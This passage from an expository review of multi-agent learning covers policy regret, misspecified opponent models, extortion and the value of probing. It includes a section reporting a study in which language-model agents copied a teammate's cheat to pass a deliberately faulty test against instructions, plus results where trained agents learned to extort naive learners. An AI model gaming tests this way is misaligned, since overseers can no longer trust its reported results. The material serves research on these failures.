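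The learner must choose its first action before it has observed its partner. The partner's opening move, b₁ or b₂, then reveals which partner it is facing, but if the learner guessed wrong, it will earn 1 per round for the rest of the game. Let p be the probability that the learner starts with a₁. Its long-run average is at most 2p + (1 − p) = 1 + p against the partner that rewards a₁, and at most 2 − p against the one that rewards a₂. These bounds add up to 3, so no strategy earns 2 against both partners, and the best worst-case average is 3/2, at p = ½. This figure averages over the learner's random first action, and in any one game the learner ends up with either 2 or 1.

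### Partners that always forgive

These partners are extreme, so Loftin and Oliehoek then ask what a learner can achieve with a partner that never punishes a mistake permanently. They compare the learner with fixed strategies of the form "always play action e".

Earlier algorithms for this problem assume a flexible partner, which means that each action e has a long-run average payoff μ(e) regardless of what happened before. If the learner plays e for s rounds in a row, its average payoff over those rounds differs from μ(e) by at most c/sʳ in expectation, where c and r > ¼ are constants that also don't depend on the history. The learner can therefore estimate μ(e) for each action by playing it for a long enough trial.

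An open-ended partner satisfies a weaker condition. A learner that commits to e forever still gets a long-run average of μ(e) from any history, but the time the average takes to settle can depend on the history and has no upper limit.

A partner that uses an ordinary learning algorithm can be open-ended without being flexible. Suppose the partner in the two-by-three game receives the same payoffs as the learner and uses fictitious play, so it chooses its best response to the frequencies of the learner's past actions. The learner has played a₁ for 100 rounds and now tries a₂. The partner keeps playing b₁ until a₂ has become the more frequent action, so the learner earns nothing for about 100 rounds and then 2 per round for as long as it keeps playing a₂. If it stops after 50 rounds, it will estimate the value of a₂ as 0 instead of 2. If it had first played a₁ for 10,000 rounds, it would have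 to play a₂ for about 10,000 rounds before the partner switched.

Fictitious play is slow to change, although it was not designed to punish other agents. Loftin and Oliehoek prove that it is open-ended with respect to fixed actions in every fully cooperative game with finitely many actions. They also mention an algorithm that can handle growing trial lengths, but only if the lengths grow more slowly than the fourth root of the number of rounds played, whereas with fictitious play they grow in proportion to that number.

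### The impossibility theorem

Loftin and Oliehoek's main theorem uses a game in which both players choose from the same N actions and the learner earns 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. Adaptive regret is the long-run average that the best fixed action would have earned from the start, minus the learner's own average, with the partner reacting to each in its own way. For any N of at least 3, any learning algorithm and any δ between 0 and (N − 2)/N, there is an open-ended partner that causes an adaptive regret of at least

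½ [(N − 2)/N − δ]².

Since δ can be arbitrarily small, the bound is about 0.06 for three actions and 0.32 for ten, and it approaches 0.5 as N grows.

The proof constructs a partner that knows the learner's algorithm. If the algorithm eventually settles on one action, the partner plays at random until the learner has almost certainly settled. After that, the partner rewards only the action the learner was least likely to settle on. It matches that action if the learner played it in the previous round, and otherwise keeps playing at random. The learner then typically stays with an action that earns 1/N and never discovers the one that would earn 1.

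If the algorithm never stops exploring, the partner works out how long the learner is likely to stay with its current action, plays at random for that long, and then begins to match. Every action would earn 1 if the learner stuck with it, but the learner nearly always leaves too early. At each new trial, the partner halves the chance of error it allows itself, so the learner would have to stay even longer to be matched. Longer trials don't help the learner, because the partner predicts those too. If an algorithm might either settle or keep exploring, the partner uses whichever of the two methods does more damage.

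The learner in this proof loses because it can never finish an experiment, even though no action does irreversible damage. But the partner has to know a great deal, and its strategy may not be computable for algorithms that aren't guaranteed to settle. Loftin and Oliehoek leave open whether a computable learner could succeed against every computable open-ended partner. Their theorem rules out a guarantee that covers all open-ended partners, but it is no reason to expect robot A to fail with the particular B it meets in the corridor.

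### Regret that counts the reaction

Researchers often judge a learner by its regret, the payoff it lost by not playing the best fixed action throughout. When the other agent reacts, there are two ways to calculate this. Let uₜ(a₁, …, aₜ) be the payoff in round t, which may depend on all the learner's actions so far because the other agent has responded to them. After T rounds,

external regret = max over a of Σ [uₜ(a₁, …, aₜ₋₁, a) − uₜ(a₁, …, aₜ)]

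policy regret = max over a of Σ [uₜ(a, …, a) − uₜ(a₁, …, aₜ)].

External regret keeps the other agent's actual behaviour and changes only the learner's current action. Policy regret asks what the learner would have earned if it had played a from the beginning and the other agent had reacted to that. The two give opposite verdicts on 100 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against grim trigger:

| Learner | Payoff | External regret | Policy regret |
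|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 300 | 200 | 0 |
| Always defects | 104 | 0 | 196 |

The learner that ended the cooperation made no mistake as measured by external regret, because defecting is the best response to a partner that defects. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example in which two tit-for-tat players cooperate throughout yet accumulate external regret in every round.

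Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, defined policy regret to deal with this problem. They observed that an algorithm can lower its external regret by provoking the other agent until every alternative looks equally bad. Arora, Dinitz and colleagues (2018), in *Policy Regret in Repeated Games*, proved that low regret by one measure can guarantee high regret by the other, even when the opponent has a short memory.

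### How much memory matters

If policy regret grows more slowly than T, the learner's average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. The 2012 paper proves that no learner can guarantee this against every reacting opponent. Suppose the learner opens with action y with probability p. In every later round, the opponent gives the learner a reward of 0 if it opened with y, and 1 otherwise. The learner's expected total reward is then about pT lower than if it had always played a different action. With two actions, the opponent can pick y so that p is at least one half. External regret is zero throughout, because the learner's actions after the first round don't affect its reward.

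The learner can do better if the opponent forgets. Suppose that the payoff depends only on the learner's current action and the m before it. Arora and colleagues take an ordinary learning algorithm and slow it down:

1. Divide the T rounds into batches of τ rounds, with τ larger than m.
2. Let the algorithm choose one action per batch, and repeat it throughout the batch.
3. Give the algorithm the average payoff of the batch, as if it had played a single round.

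Only the first m rounds of each batch still reflect earlier actions. If the ordinary algorithm's external regret over J rounds is at most R(J), the slowed-down version has policy regret of at most

τR(T/τ) + Tm/τ + τ.

Longer batches reduce the middle term, which comes from the opponent's memory, but leave the algorithm fewer chances to learn. When R(J) grows as the square root of J, the best τ grows as T^(1/3) and policy regret grows as T^(2/3).

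| What the learner chooses | External regret of the original algorithm | Policy regret in batches |
|---|---|---|
| One of k options | J^(1/2) | T^(2/3) |
| A point, with linear losses | J^(2/3) | T^(3/4) |
| A subset, with submodular losses (diminishing returns) | J^(2/3) | T^(3/4) |
| A point, with convex losses | J^(3/4) | T^(4/5) |

These rates are slow. At T^(2/3), the learner needs a thousand times as many rounds to cut its average loss to a tenth.

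Memory here means memory of the learner's actions, so grim trigger has unlimited memory. Chakraborty and Stone also count the partner's own actions, which gives grim trigger a memory of one. Liu and colleagues show that limiting memory in this second sense is not enough, because an agent can carry information about the distant past forward in its own moves. They instead require memory to fade. If two histories share their last L joint actions, the partner's probability of taking any given action may differ between them by a factor of at most 1/(1 − γᴸ⁺¹), where γ is below 1.

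This too is a strong assumption. One of their efficient algorithms requires γ to be at most ⅛ in a two-player game. A partner that cooperates 80 per cent of the time after good treatment would still have to cooperate at least 77 per cent of the time after any other treatment. Such a partner barely reacts to how it is treated, so a learner could probe it at little risk.

### Games with states

The corridor has positions and a sequence of moves, so a Markov game describes it better than a repeated choice does. Nguyen-Tang and Arora (2024), in *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries*, study policy regret in such games. The learner picks a policy for each episode, and the opponent responds with a policy of its own that may depend on all the learner's policies so far, including the current one. They identify three barriers:

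- If the opponent has unlimited memory, policy regret can grow in proportion to the number of episodes T.
- If the opponent's way of responding may change arbitrarily between episodes, the number of episodes needed can grow exponentially with the length of an episode. This happens even with an opponent that ignores the learner's policies.
- If the opponent always responds to the current policy in the same way, regret can still grow with T until the learner has tried a number of episodes comparable to its number of policies. The opponent's response to one policy may reveal nothing about its response to another.

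Even small games have a great many policies. With ten states, ten steps and two actions, there are 2¹⁰⁰ deterministic ones, or about 10³⁰.

Nguyen-Tang and Arora therefore also assume that the opponent is consistent. If two of the learner's policies agree in some state at some step, the opponent must respond to both in the same way there. In the ten-state game the learner then has only 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 responses to learn, and policy regret grows as the square root of T. This is slower than the T^(2/3) growth that other researchers have proved unavoidable for a choice among k options, because here the opponent's rule for responding never changes.

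If opponents remember several episodes, the learner must know an upper limit on their memory and keep each policy for a while before relying on the data. The method must also search every policy, which no computer can do when there are 10³⁰. *Policy-Regret Minimization in Markov Games with Function Approximation* (Nguyen-Tang and Arora, 2025) extended the square-root rate to a wide class of games with too many states to list.

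### When the learner sees only part of the situation

Real robots rely on sensors and cannot observe everything the other robot observes. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (Arora, 2026) proves the square-root rate in this setting too, for opponents with limited memory. The proof assumes that the opponent's response changes smoothly with the learner's policy, and that a short run of the learner's observations can reveal a wrong model of the environment. A matching lower bound shows that no algorithm can improve on this rate, even when the learner sees everything and the opponent never reacts. Under these assumptions, the opponent's reactions therefore do not worsen the dependence on T.

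The algorithm plays a single policy in each stage. It discards the data from the first few episodes, which give the opponent time to adapt to the policy. It then collects data in rounds of up to 2, 4, 8 and so on episodes. After each round, it compares how well its current model and the best available model explain everything observed so far, and ends the stage if the gap is too large. Arora proves that without this check, a single ill-informed commitment can last for a fixed fraction of all the episodes.

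For a probing robot, this test is better than a schedule fixed in advance, but it responds only to failed predictions, not to harm. If B brakes hard every time and A predicts this correctly, the test gives A no reason to stop probing.

Arora also covers opponents whose memory fades, where each past policy loses a constant share of its influence per episode. The waiting period after each change of policy is then about log(2T)/(1 − γ), where T is the number of episodes and γ is the share of influence that remains after one episode. Over 10,000 episodes, the wait is about 100 episodes if γ is 0.9 and about 1,000 if it is 0.99. As γ gets closer to 1, the wait becomes so long that, for practical purposes, the opponent never forgets.

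### What the ways out concede

Researchers have proposed several ways around these impossibility results, each with a limitation. Chakraborty and Stone exclude unforgiving opponents by assumption. Their algorithm, Convergence with Model Learning and Safety, guarantees near-optimal play only against memory-bounded opponents that still allow it after any initial series of exploratory moves. This assumption is reasonable in theory but awkward to check in practice, because the only way to find out whether B is forgiving is to take an action that could permanently prevent near-optimal play if B is not.

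Assuming that the partner responds similarly to similar policies makes learning feasible, but restricts how the partner may reason. In games with several steps, a self-interested opponent often wouldn't behave consistently, although Nguyen-Tang and Arora argue that it would. Whether B should enter the corridor depends on whether A will back out when they meet in the middle. Two policies of A that agree at the entrance but differ in the middle can call for different responses at the entrance, which a consistent B cannot give. A consistent B also cannot respond to A pushing in at one place by becoming cautious everywhere. Arora's smoothness condition is similar, since it ties B's response at each step to what B could predict about A's action at that step.

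Loftin and Oliehoek suggest assuming that the partner adapts rationally, though they offer no guarantee for this approach. In one version, the partner uses the simplest of its best responses to what it believes about the learner. If the partner is certain that the learner will play a₁, it won't use grim trigger, because "always b₁" earns as much and is simpler. But if it thinks a₁ and a₂ are equally likely, a complicated strategy that adapts to the learner can be rational.

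Çelikok, Bandyopadhyay and Loftin (2025), in *Social Cooperation in Conversational AI Agents*, turned a related idea into a theorem. They imagine an office assistant that keeps allocating work unfairly, until the staff stop telling it about their personal constraints and their manager gives up on it. They then ask what an AI system would need to know about a group of people to avoid this, and test two assumptions:

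- Each member has low external regret whatever the partner does. This alone is not enough, because members may settle into an outcome that is bad for everyone and have no reason to reveal their preferences.
- Any two members cooperate well with each other. This is not enough either. Members might recognise each other by a kind of handshake and punish any wrong move for the rest of the interaction, so an outsider would have to imitate them perfectly.

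Under both assumptions, the AI system can imitate a member just long enough to learn its partner's preferences, then commit to a strategy that the partner will adapt to. It needs recordings of members interacting with each other, and the number the proof requires grows exponentially with the length of the imitation. With two actions, two possible sets of preferences and five rounds of imitation, the formula requires about 36 million recorded interactions to reduce the imitation error to 0.1. Real systems might need far fewer, but the theorem does not guarantee this.

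Making the two assumptions also means giving up mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. Çelikok and colleagues define good cooperation as doing about as well as in the best equilibria of a single round, and in one round of the prisoner's dilemma the only equilibrium is for both players to defect. Their approach suits games like Loftin and Oliehoek's two-by-three game when both players share the payoffs, because a partner with low regret would not keep playing b₃ for a payoff of 1 when it could earn 2.

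A regret measure can also leave the partner unrestricted and ignore early mistakes. Loftin and Oliehoek's "open-ended regret" compares the learner with what a fixed strategy could still earn after the worst possible start. Against grim trigger in the prisoner's dilemma, this lowers the standard from 3 per round to 1, so a learner that defects at once and ruins the partnership has no regret. The 2018 version of policy regret can be similarly lenient, because it may consider only how the partner would have reacted to the last m actions. These measures help judge how well an agent recovers from a mistake, but a designer who wants A to avoid the mistake needs a measure that counts it. Loftin and Oliehoek's impossibility theorem still holds under open-ended regret, because the partners in its proof never hold early mistakes against the learner.

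## How a wrong or manipulated model leads to harm

A probe can do harm by provoking the other agent, but a wrong model of that agent can do harm even without provocation, because the modelling agent chooses its actions based on the model's predictions. The model may be wrong because none of its hypotheses matches the other agent, or because the other agent has kept learning since the data were collected. Another agent may also steer what the modelling agent learns, in which case even an accurate model can leave the modelling agent worse off.

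### When no hypothesis is true

Suppose robot A considers two possible types for robot B. An accommodating B yields with probability 0.9 and a stubborn B with probability 0.1. The real B yields with probability 0.6. A gives both types equal priors and updates by Bayes' rule, so each yield multiplies the odds in favour of "accommodating" by nine and each refusal divides them by nine. After ten meetings with six yields and four refusals, the odds are 81 to 1. After a hundred meetings in the same proportion, they are 9²⁰ to 1, and A is practically certain that B yields with probability 0.9 when the true probability is 0.6.

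A now considers a manoeuvre, such as entering the corridor when B is already in it, that is worth +1 if B yields and −3 if it doesn't. Its average value is

- according to A's model: 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 3 = +0.6
- in fact: 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6.

At the start, with both types equally likely, A would have valued the manoeuvre at −1 and avoided it. Learning about B led A to make the mistake, and as long as its list of types stays the same, more data of the same kind will only make A more confident.

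The posterior settles on 0.9 because that hypothesis is closer to the truth, as measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence. If B really takes action a with probability p(a) and a hypothesis gives it probability q(a), the divergence is

D(p‖q) = Σ p(a) ln [p(a) / q(a)],

where the sum runs over B's actions. It comes to 0.31 for the accommodating type and 0.75 for the stubborn one. Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, built a theory of games on this measure. In a Berk-Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is optimal given its beliefs, and its beliefs put all their weight on the hypotheses that fit best, however badly those fit. Esponda and Pouzo proved that if the behaviour of players with wrong models settles down, it settles on an equilibrium of this kind. *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part I* (2026) notes that the same holds in many problems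 where a lone, short-sighted learner's action settles down.

The learner's own behaviour can affect which hypothesis fits best. Suppose B watches A approach, and yields at 90 per cent of the meetings where A hangs back but only 30 per cent of those where A pushes in. A's model cannot represent this, because it assumes that B yields with one fixed probability. With the payoffs of Chicken, A pushes in whenever its estimate of that probability is above two thirds. Pushing in lowers the estimate and hanging back raises it, so A settles into pushing in at about 39 per cent of meetings, with an estimate very close to two thirds. It earns 4.2 per meeting on average, but would earn 5.6 by always hanging back. A never stops trying both actions, so it has enough data to notice the difference. But none of its hypotheses allows for B reacting to A, so A never treats the data as evidence against the model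 as a whole.

Many errors do no harm. If A lost only 1 point for a refusal, the manoeuvre's true value would be +0.2, and A would be right to make it even though its model's estimate was +0.8. Albrecht and colleagues, in work on types, give a general condition for harmless errors. An agent with the wrong types completes its task as reliably and quickly as one that knows the true types if, in both cases, play moves between groups of equivalent states with the same probabilities. Checking this condition requires the true types, so a designer can do it in a simulator but A can't do it in the hospital.

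### Why a longer list may not help

If B's behaviour is a fixed probability, A can solve the problem with a finer list of candidate probabilities, say 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9. This stops working when B reasons about A the way A reasons about B. B's strategy is then a best response to B's beliefs about A, and A needs that strategy on its list. A's best response to the extended list may in turn be missing from B's list, and adding it there may change what B does. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that when one agent moves to a better policy, the new policy may not be among the other agent's original hypotheses.

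Game theorists call this the grain of truth problem, after a 1993 paper by Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer. The problem is to find a reasonably large set of strategies that also contains the best responses of agents whose beliefs range over that set. Later researchers proved several impossibility results, and the known solutions covered only small sets. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) constructs a set that contains every strategy a computer can carry out, together with the best responses. The construction uses a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it. Agents with beliefs over this set eventually play close to a Nash equilibrium when they repeat a game they know.

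The solution is mainly of theoretical interest. A computer can approximate these strategies more and more closely, but it can never determine how close the approximation is. A robot with a dozen hand-written types has no such guarantee, and another learning robot's behaviour is likely to fall outside its list eventually.

Planning adds to the danger because a planner searches for the policy that scores highest under the model, and a high score may come from the model's mistake. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves a general version of this for a single agent's model of its environment. If the agent can choose from a broad enough range of policies, any model that does not rank them all correctly will rank some policy above another that is actually better, unless it rates them all equal.

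### Testing a model instead of ranking it

A posterior compares the types on the list with one another. A posterior of 0.99 for "accommodating" means that the other types fit much worse, and it would come out the same if all of them fitted badly. Albrecht and colleagues therefore designed a statistical test that can reject a hypothesis outright, without needing a better one to put in its place. It runs during the interaction:

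1. At each step, record the action that B took and the probabilities that the hypothesis gave to all of B's actions.
2. Draw an action at random from those probabilities. Over time these draws form an artificial record of what B might have done if the hypothesis were true.
3. Score both records for how well they fit the hypothesis, and average the difference in scores over the steps so far. One score compares the probability of each action taken with that of the likeliest action at that step. Another compares how often each action occurred with how often the hypothesis predicted it.
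4. Draw more artificial records, fifty in the main experiments, and compute the same difference for each. Fit a curve to the results, which gives the differences to expect by chance.
5. Reject the hypothesis if the real difference is too unusual, with a p-value below 0.01.

Suppose B has refused to yield at eight of twenty meetings. The odds in favour of the accommodating type over the stubborn one are then 6,561 to 1, so the posterior probability of the accommodating type is close to 1. A statistical test would still reject that type, because an agent that yielded with probability 0.9 would refuse eight or more times in only about one of every 2,400 sets of twenty meetings.

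Albrecht and colleagues first tried the test on agents that drew their actions from a random sequence of probabilities and never reacted to other agents. They ran 1,000 interactions of 10,000 steps each, half with a correct hypothesis and half with a wrong one. With up to twenty actions available to the agents, the test decided correctly at close to 100 per cent of steps for most combinations of scores. It did badly when it used only the frequencies of actions, because these random agents look the same on average.

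The results were worse for agents that adapt. In 78 two-by-two games, the test usually accepted correct hypotheses but had mixed success in rejecting wrong ones. Albrecht and colleagues attribute this to the test's reliance on whatever evidence the modelling agent's ordinary behaviour produces. If the hypothesis is wrong only about how B responds to a push, and A never pushes, the test cannot detect the error. When the modelling agent acted at random, accuracy improved greatly for agents built as decision trees but stayed fairly low for those built as neural networks.

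The test works best when the agent acts at random, but random actions constantly probe the other agent and could set off a grim trigger. Rejecting the model also leaves A without one. Albrecht and colleagues suggest that A could then try a new set of types or fall back on its maximin strategy. In Chicken, that strategy is to yield, and it bounds the loss from any wrong model.

### When the other agent has moved on

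An accurate model can become wrong when the other agent changes its behaviour, and a model that averages over all past meetings adjusts slowly. Suppose B yields with probability 0.9 for a hundred meetings, during which A gains 60 points from its manoeuvre, and then with probability 0.6. A keeps making the manoeuvre for about another hundred meetings, because its estimate of B's yielding is still too high, and loses the 60 points it had gained.

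Some methods relearn their model when they detect that the opponent has changed. *Learning to Model Opponent Learning* (2020) notes that these methods require the opponent to keep the same policy while they model it. If the robots meet five times a day and B retrains every night, A gets at most five observations of each policy. Other methods assume that the opponent switches between a known set of strategies. According to *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017), if the opponent adds a new strategy to the set, such a method will respond suboptimally after most changes. The survey also covers methods that build their models from scratch and can recognise a strategy when it returns, but these do not account for an opponent that reasons about the agent using them.

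When both agents adapt to old models of each other, the errors can feed on themselves. Suppose that both delivery robots retrain every weekend on the past week's meetings, and that in the first week both yield:

| Week | What each robot predicts of the other | What both robots do | Payoff to each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | Yield | 6 |
| 2 | It yields | Go | 0 |
| 3 | It goes | Yield | 6 |
| 4 | It yields | Go | 0 |

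Each model describes the previous week perfectly but is wrong throughout the next. Every second week, the robots collide or jam each time they meet. Neither learns anything that would end the cycle, because each new model is as accurate about the past as the last one was.

Using older data dampens the swings. If each robot counts all past meetings instead of only last week's, both end up going at one meeting in three, and each correctly estimates that the other yields two thirds of the time. But they go at the same meetings, so they block each other a third of the time. If they each went independently at one meeting in three, they would block each other only a ninth of the time. Checking only the frequencies would not reveal an error in either model. Weis and colleagues also keep old data in one of their two training methods, which retrains its predictive model on the interactions from every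 earlier round. They describe this as a common way to make training more stable.

In this example, the robots could stop colliding by retraining in alternate weeks. A would learn that B yields and would start going, and B would then learn that A goes and would keep yielding. From then on, however, A would get 7 and B would get 2, only because A retrained first. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* cites a related warning from economics, the Lucas critique of 1976, that a policy based on an estimated model can fail once people adapt to the policy.

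### How one agent can extort another

B can also influence A's learning to its own advantage. The crude way is to always go. A correctly learns that B never yields, so its best response is to always yield, which gives A a payoff of 2 and B a payoff of 7. A subtler way is extortion, in which one agent makes cooperation just rewarding enough for the other to cooperate and keeps most of the gain.

The prisoner's dilemma that Weis and colleagues use pays each agent 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. An agent that defects alone earns 2, and its partner loses 1. An extorter in this game could follow the rule below:

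| Last round | Probability that the extorter cooperates |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 0.8 |
| Only the extorter cooperated | 0.3 |
| Only the partner cooperated | 0.5 |
| Both defected | 0 |

A partner that always defects soon earns nothing. One that always cooperates averages about 0.43 per round, while the extorter averages about 1.29, exactly three times as much. Always cooperating is the partner's best response, so a partner that adapts towards higher payoffs will tend to adopt it. William Press and Freeman Dyson discovered extortion strategies of this kind in 2012.

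The partner in this example loses out because the extorter can count on it to play a best response. This can happen even when the partner predicts the extorter accurately, so a statistical test would give no grounds for rejecting its model. A guaranteed minimum payoff would not protect it either, because it already earns more than its maximin value of 0.

Weis and colleagues showed that learning agents can discover extortion by themselves. They took an agent that had learned to adapt to fixed strategies within an episode, froze its weights and trained a new agent against it alone. The new agent learned to push the frozen one into cooperating on unfair terms. Its reward was about 0.9 per round, slightly less than it would have earned from fair cooperation but more than its victim earned. With a different training algorithm, the exploiting agent earned about 1.25, though its irregular play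 suggests it had found a more complicated weakness.

Freezing the victim's weights did not protect it, because it still adapted to what happened during the episode. A robot whose manufacturer stops its training after sale could therefore still be manipulated if it adjusts to whoever it meets.

In earlier experiments, Meulemans and colleagues found a slower kind of extortion. The victims were naive learners, which change their policies only between episodes. The other agent learned to extort them even if it began by always defecting. Over many episodes, it first got the naive learner to defect less, then exploited this towards the end.

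### Extortion as a route to cooperation

The same weakness can lead to a good outcome when both agents have it. Weis and colleagues took two agents that had learned to extort and trained them against each other. Each agent's attempts at extortion moved the other towards cooperation during the episode, and training reinforced this change, making both increasingly cooperative. The result was less reliable with the other training algorithm. The agents at first moved towards cooperation, but in some runs they fell back into mutual defection.

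Meulemans and colleagues had found the same shift from extortion to cooperation between two agents that took each other's learning into account. The shift also depended on who else was in the training group. A group that included naive learners came to cooperate, but a group of only learning-aware agents remained in mutual defection. The naive learners gave the others a reason to try something other than defection, because only an agent that visibly learns can reward an attempt to influence it.

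Their analysis also explains some of the behaviour of LOLA, which anticipates the other agent's next learning step. Two LOLA agents cooperated when each looked only a few steps ahead, but when they looked many steps ahead, they tried to extort each other and both earned little reward. A new naive learner trained against one of these far-sighted policies cooperated on unfair terms.

A designer who made an agent impossible to influence would protect it from extortion but would also give other agents less reason to cooperate with it. Being manipulated also does not always leave an agent with less reward. Meulemans and colleagues tested their agents in a game where two players pick apples that grow more slowly as a river gets dirtier. Each player can clean the river or temporarily freeze the other with a "zap". The learning-aware agents got naive learners to zap less and do more than their share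 of the cleaning, yet the naive learners still earned more than they did alongside agents trained with other methods.

These results support adaptation among agents of roughly equal ability. They are weaker evidence for adaptation by a simple robot that meets an agent trained specifically to exploit it, which is the frozen agent's situation. The experiments also leave out people who are affected by the game but not playing it. Two robots could learn to cooperate by taking turns at full speed through the corridor, which would benefit both robots but be worse for the nurse with the trolley.

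### Cheating that spreads between language-model agents

An agent can pick up harmful behaviour from others even if nobody intends it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents built on released large language models. The agents read each other's work and change what they do next by imitating it. Their weights stay fixed, and unlike the agents in the prisoner's dilemma experiments, they do not build explicit models of each other's policies.

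Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the visible tests required a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade special code to get past the tests and told agents to report a task they could not complete. An agent cheated if it passed the faulty test anyway, for instance by writing code that returned the wrong answer. Of the agents working alone, 7 per cent cheated. In teams that shared a record of everyone's submissions, 94 per cent of those who saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted went on to cheat, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work.

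One accepted cheat had most of the effect. The table gives the percentage of agents that cheated in an experiment that varied the number.

| Model | No accepted cheat | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44 | 96 | 100 |
| gpt-4.1 | 9 | 86 | 94 |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17 | 58 | 68 |

Claude Opus 5.5 was the exception, reporting the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid warns that the models may rank differently in other settings, since another 2026 study found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than a GPT model.

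The label seems to have worked partly as permission to cheat. Simply telling lone agents that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests led 30 of 68 to cheat, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record and were not told this. Adding a line to the record saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96 to 68 per cent. But the cheat also showed agents how to pass a test that correct code could not pass, which may be why rejection did not stop it. When an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated.

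The cheating carried over to new work within the same conversation. On a second problem with an empty record, the cheating rate was 70 per cent among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat and 32 per cent among those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39 per cent. The effect therefore depended largely on what was in the agent's context, which fits the finding that an agent with frozen weights can still change its behaviour under another agent's influence.

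Vaid also placed one cheater in networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the code of six neighbours with no labels. Cheating rose from 11 per cent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 per cent three rounds later. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. On another problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated, so how far a cheat spreads depends heavily on the task. All the tasks were programming problems with a faulty test, most of the experiments began with a planted cheat, and the first fourteen experiments used a single model. The study gives strong evidence that exposure causes copying under these conditions, but it cannot show how often a first cheat appears in ordinary use.

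Warnings from honest agents helped most if they came early. After a warning in the team chat, 20 per cent of agents copied a cheat that had no label, but 82 per cent copied one already marked as accepted in the shared record. Vaid recommends that systems accept code only after it passes hidden tests. He leaves open whether deleting a rejected cheat from the record would stop it from spreading.

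## Weighing what a probe reveals against what it costs

An agent often has to probe to get the observations that would correct a wrong model. A probe may provoke the other agent, so it makes sense to estimate first whether the likely information is worth the risk. Random exploration skips this step. An ε-greedy learner tries an apparently worse action equally often whether it is almost sure that its partner plays grim trigger or almost sure that its partner will tolerate anything. It also keeps repeating probes after it knows the answer. Designers usually start training with a high ε and lower it later, so most of the risky moves come early, when the learner has the most future payoff to lose.

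### What an answer is worth

The value of information is the return an agent can expect if it learns something before acting, minus the return it can expect without learning it. Information has no value unless at least one possible finding would change what the agent does. Dearden, Friedman and Andre (1999) applied this idea from decision theory to a single reinforcement learner in *Model-Based Bayesian Exploration*. They valued exploration by how much it could be expected to improve the learner's later decisions.

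When a partner reacts to the learner's actions, probing can reduce the learner's return by more than the information gained adds to it. One example is the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used earlier (3 each for mutual cooperation, 5 for defecting alone, 0 for cooperating alone and 1 each for mutual defection). The partner is a grim trigger with probability q and otherwise always cooperates. The game has no fixed end, and the learner discounts rewards by a factor of γ per round. As before, the learner finds out nothing about its partner by cooperating.

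If the learner always cooperates, its return is 3/(1 − γ). If it defects once to find out, it earns 5 in the first round. It can then go on earning 5 per round from an unconditional cooperator, but against a grim trigger it can get no more than 1 per round. Its expected return is

5 + γ [5(1 − q) + q] / (1 − γ).

Defecting has the higher value when 5 − 4γq > 3, which means q < 1/(2γ). At a discount factor of 0.9, this threshold is about 0.56.

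| Partner | Learner always cooperates | Learner defects to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 30 | 50 |
| Grim trigger | 30 | 14 |
| Either, with equal probability | 30 | 32 |

A learner that thinks the two kinds are equally likely should therefore defect, even though this permanently ends cooperation half the time. More patience hardly changes the result. At γ = 0.99 the threshold is 0.505, and with these payoffs it never falls below one half. The payoffs matter much more. If defecting while the other agent cooperates earned 3.5 instead of 5, the threshold at γ = 0.9 would be 0.22.

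The information from the probe has no value here, because once the learner has defected, its best plan is to keep defecting whichever partner it has. The probe is therefore worthwhile only as a gamble that the partner cooperates unconditionally. Reliable information before the first move, perhaps from another agent that had already played this partner, would be valuable, because the learner could then cooperate with a grim trigger and exploit an unconditional cooperator. At even odds, it would earn 40 on average, 8 more than the best it can do without that information.

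The learner can use what the probe reveals if the partner can forgive a defection. If tit-for-tat replaces the grim trigger, again at even odds, a learner that defects once, cooperates once and then plays its best response earns about 38.8 on average, compared with 32 for always defecting and 30 for always cooperating.

### Looking ahead over several opponent models

*Learning Models of Intelligent Agents* (Carmel and Markovitch, 1996) treats the opponent as a finite automaton, a machine with a limited number of internal states. Each state fixes the opponent's next action, and a rule moves it between states depending on what the learner does. Grim trigger needs two states, one for cooperating and one for punishing. The paper shows how to find the best strategy against a known automaton and gives an algorithm that infers the automaton from the opponent's observed behaviour.

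A learner that relies on one inferred automaton can choose a harmful action. If the learner and its partner have always cooperated, the simplest automaton that fits the partner's behaviour has a single state and always cooperates. The best response to that automaton is to defect, but the real partner may retaliate.

*How to Explore your Opponent's Strategy (almost) Optimally* therefore replaced the single model with a mixed one, a probability distribution over several automata that could all have produced the opponent's behaviour so far. A look-ahead over such a mixture works roughly like this:

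1. For each action open to the learner, work out how each automaton would respond.
2. Where the automata respond differently, split the future into branches. In each branch, keep only the automata that agree with the response and recompute their probabilities.
3. Repeat from every branch, choosing the learner's best action each time, and add up the discounted payoffs.
4. Take the first action of the plan with the highest expected total.

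In the example above, the future splits into branches after a defection but not after cooperation. When fewer automata remain in a branch, the planner can make better decisions there. The higher payoffs later in that branch already reflect this benefit, so the planner needs no separate reward for curiosity.

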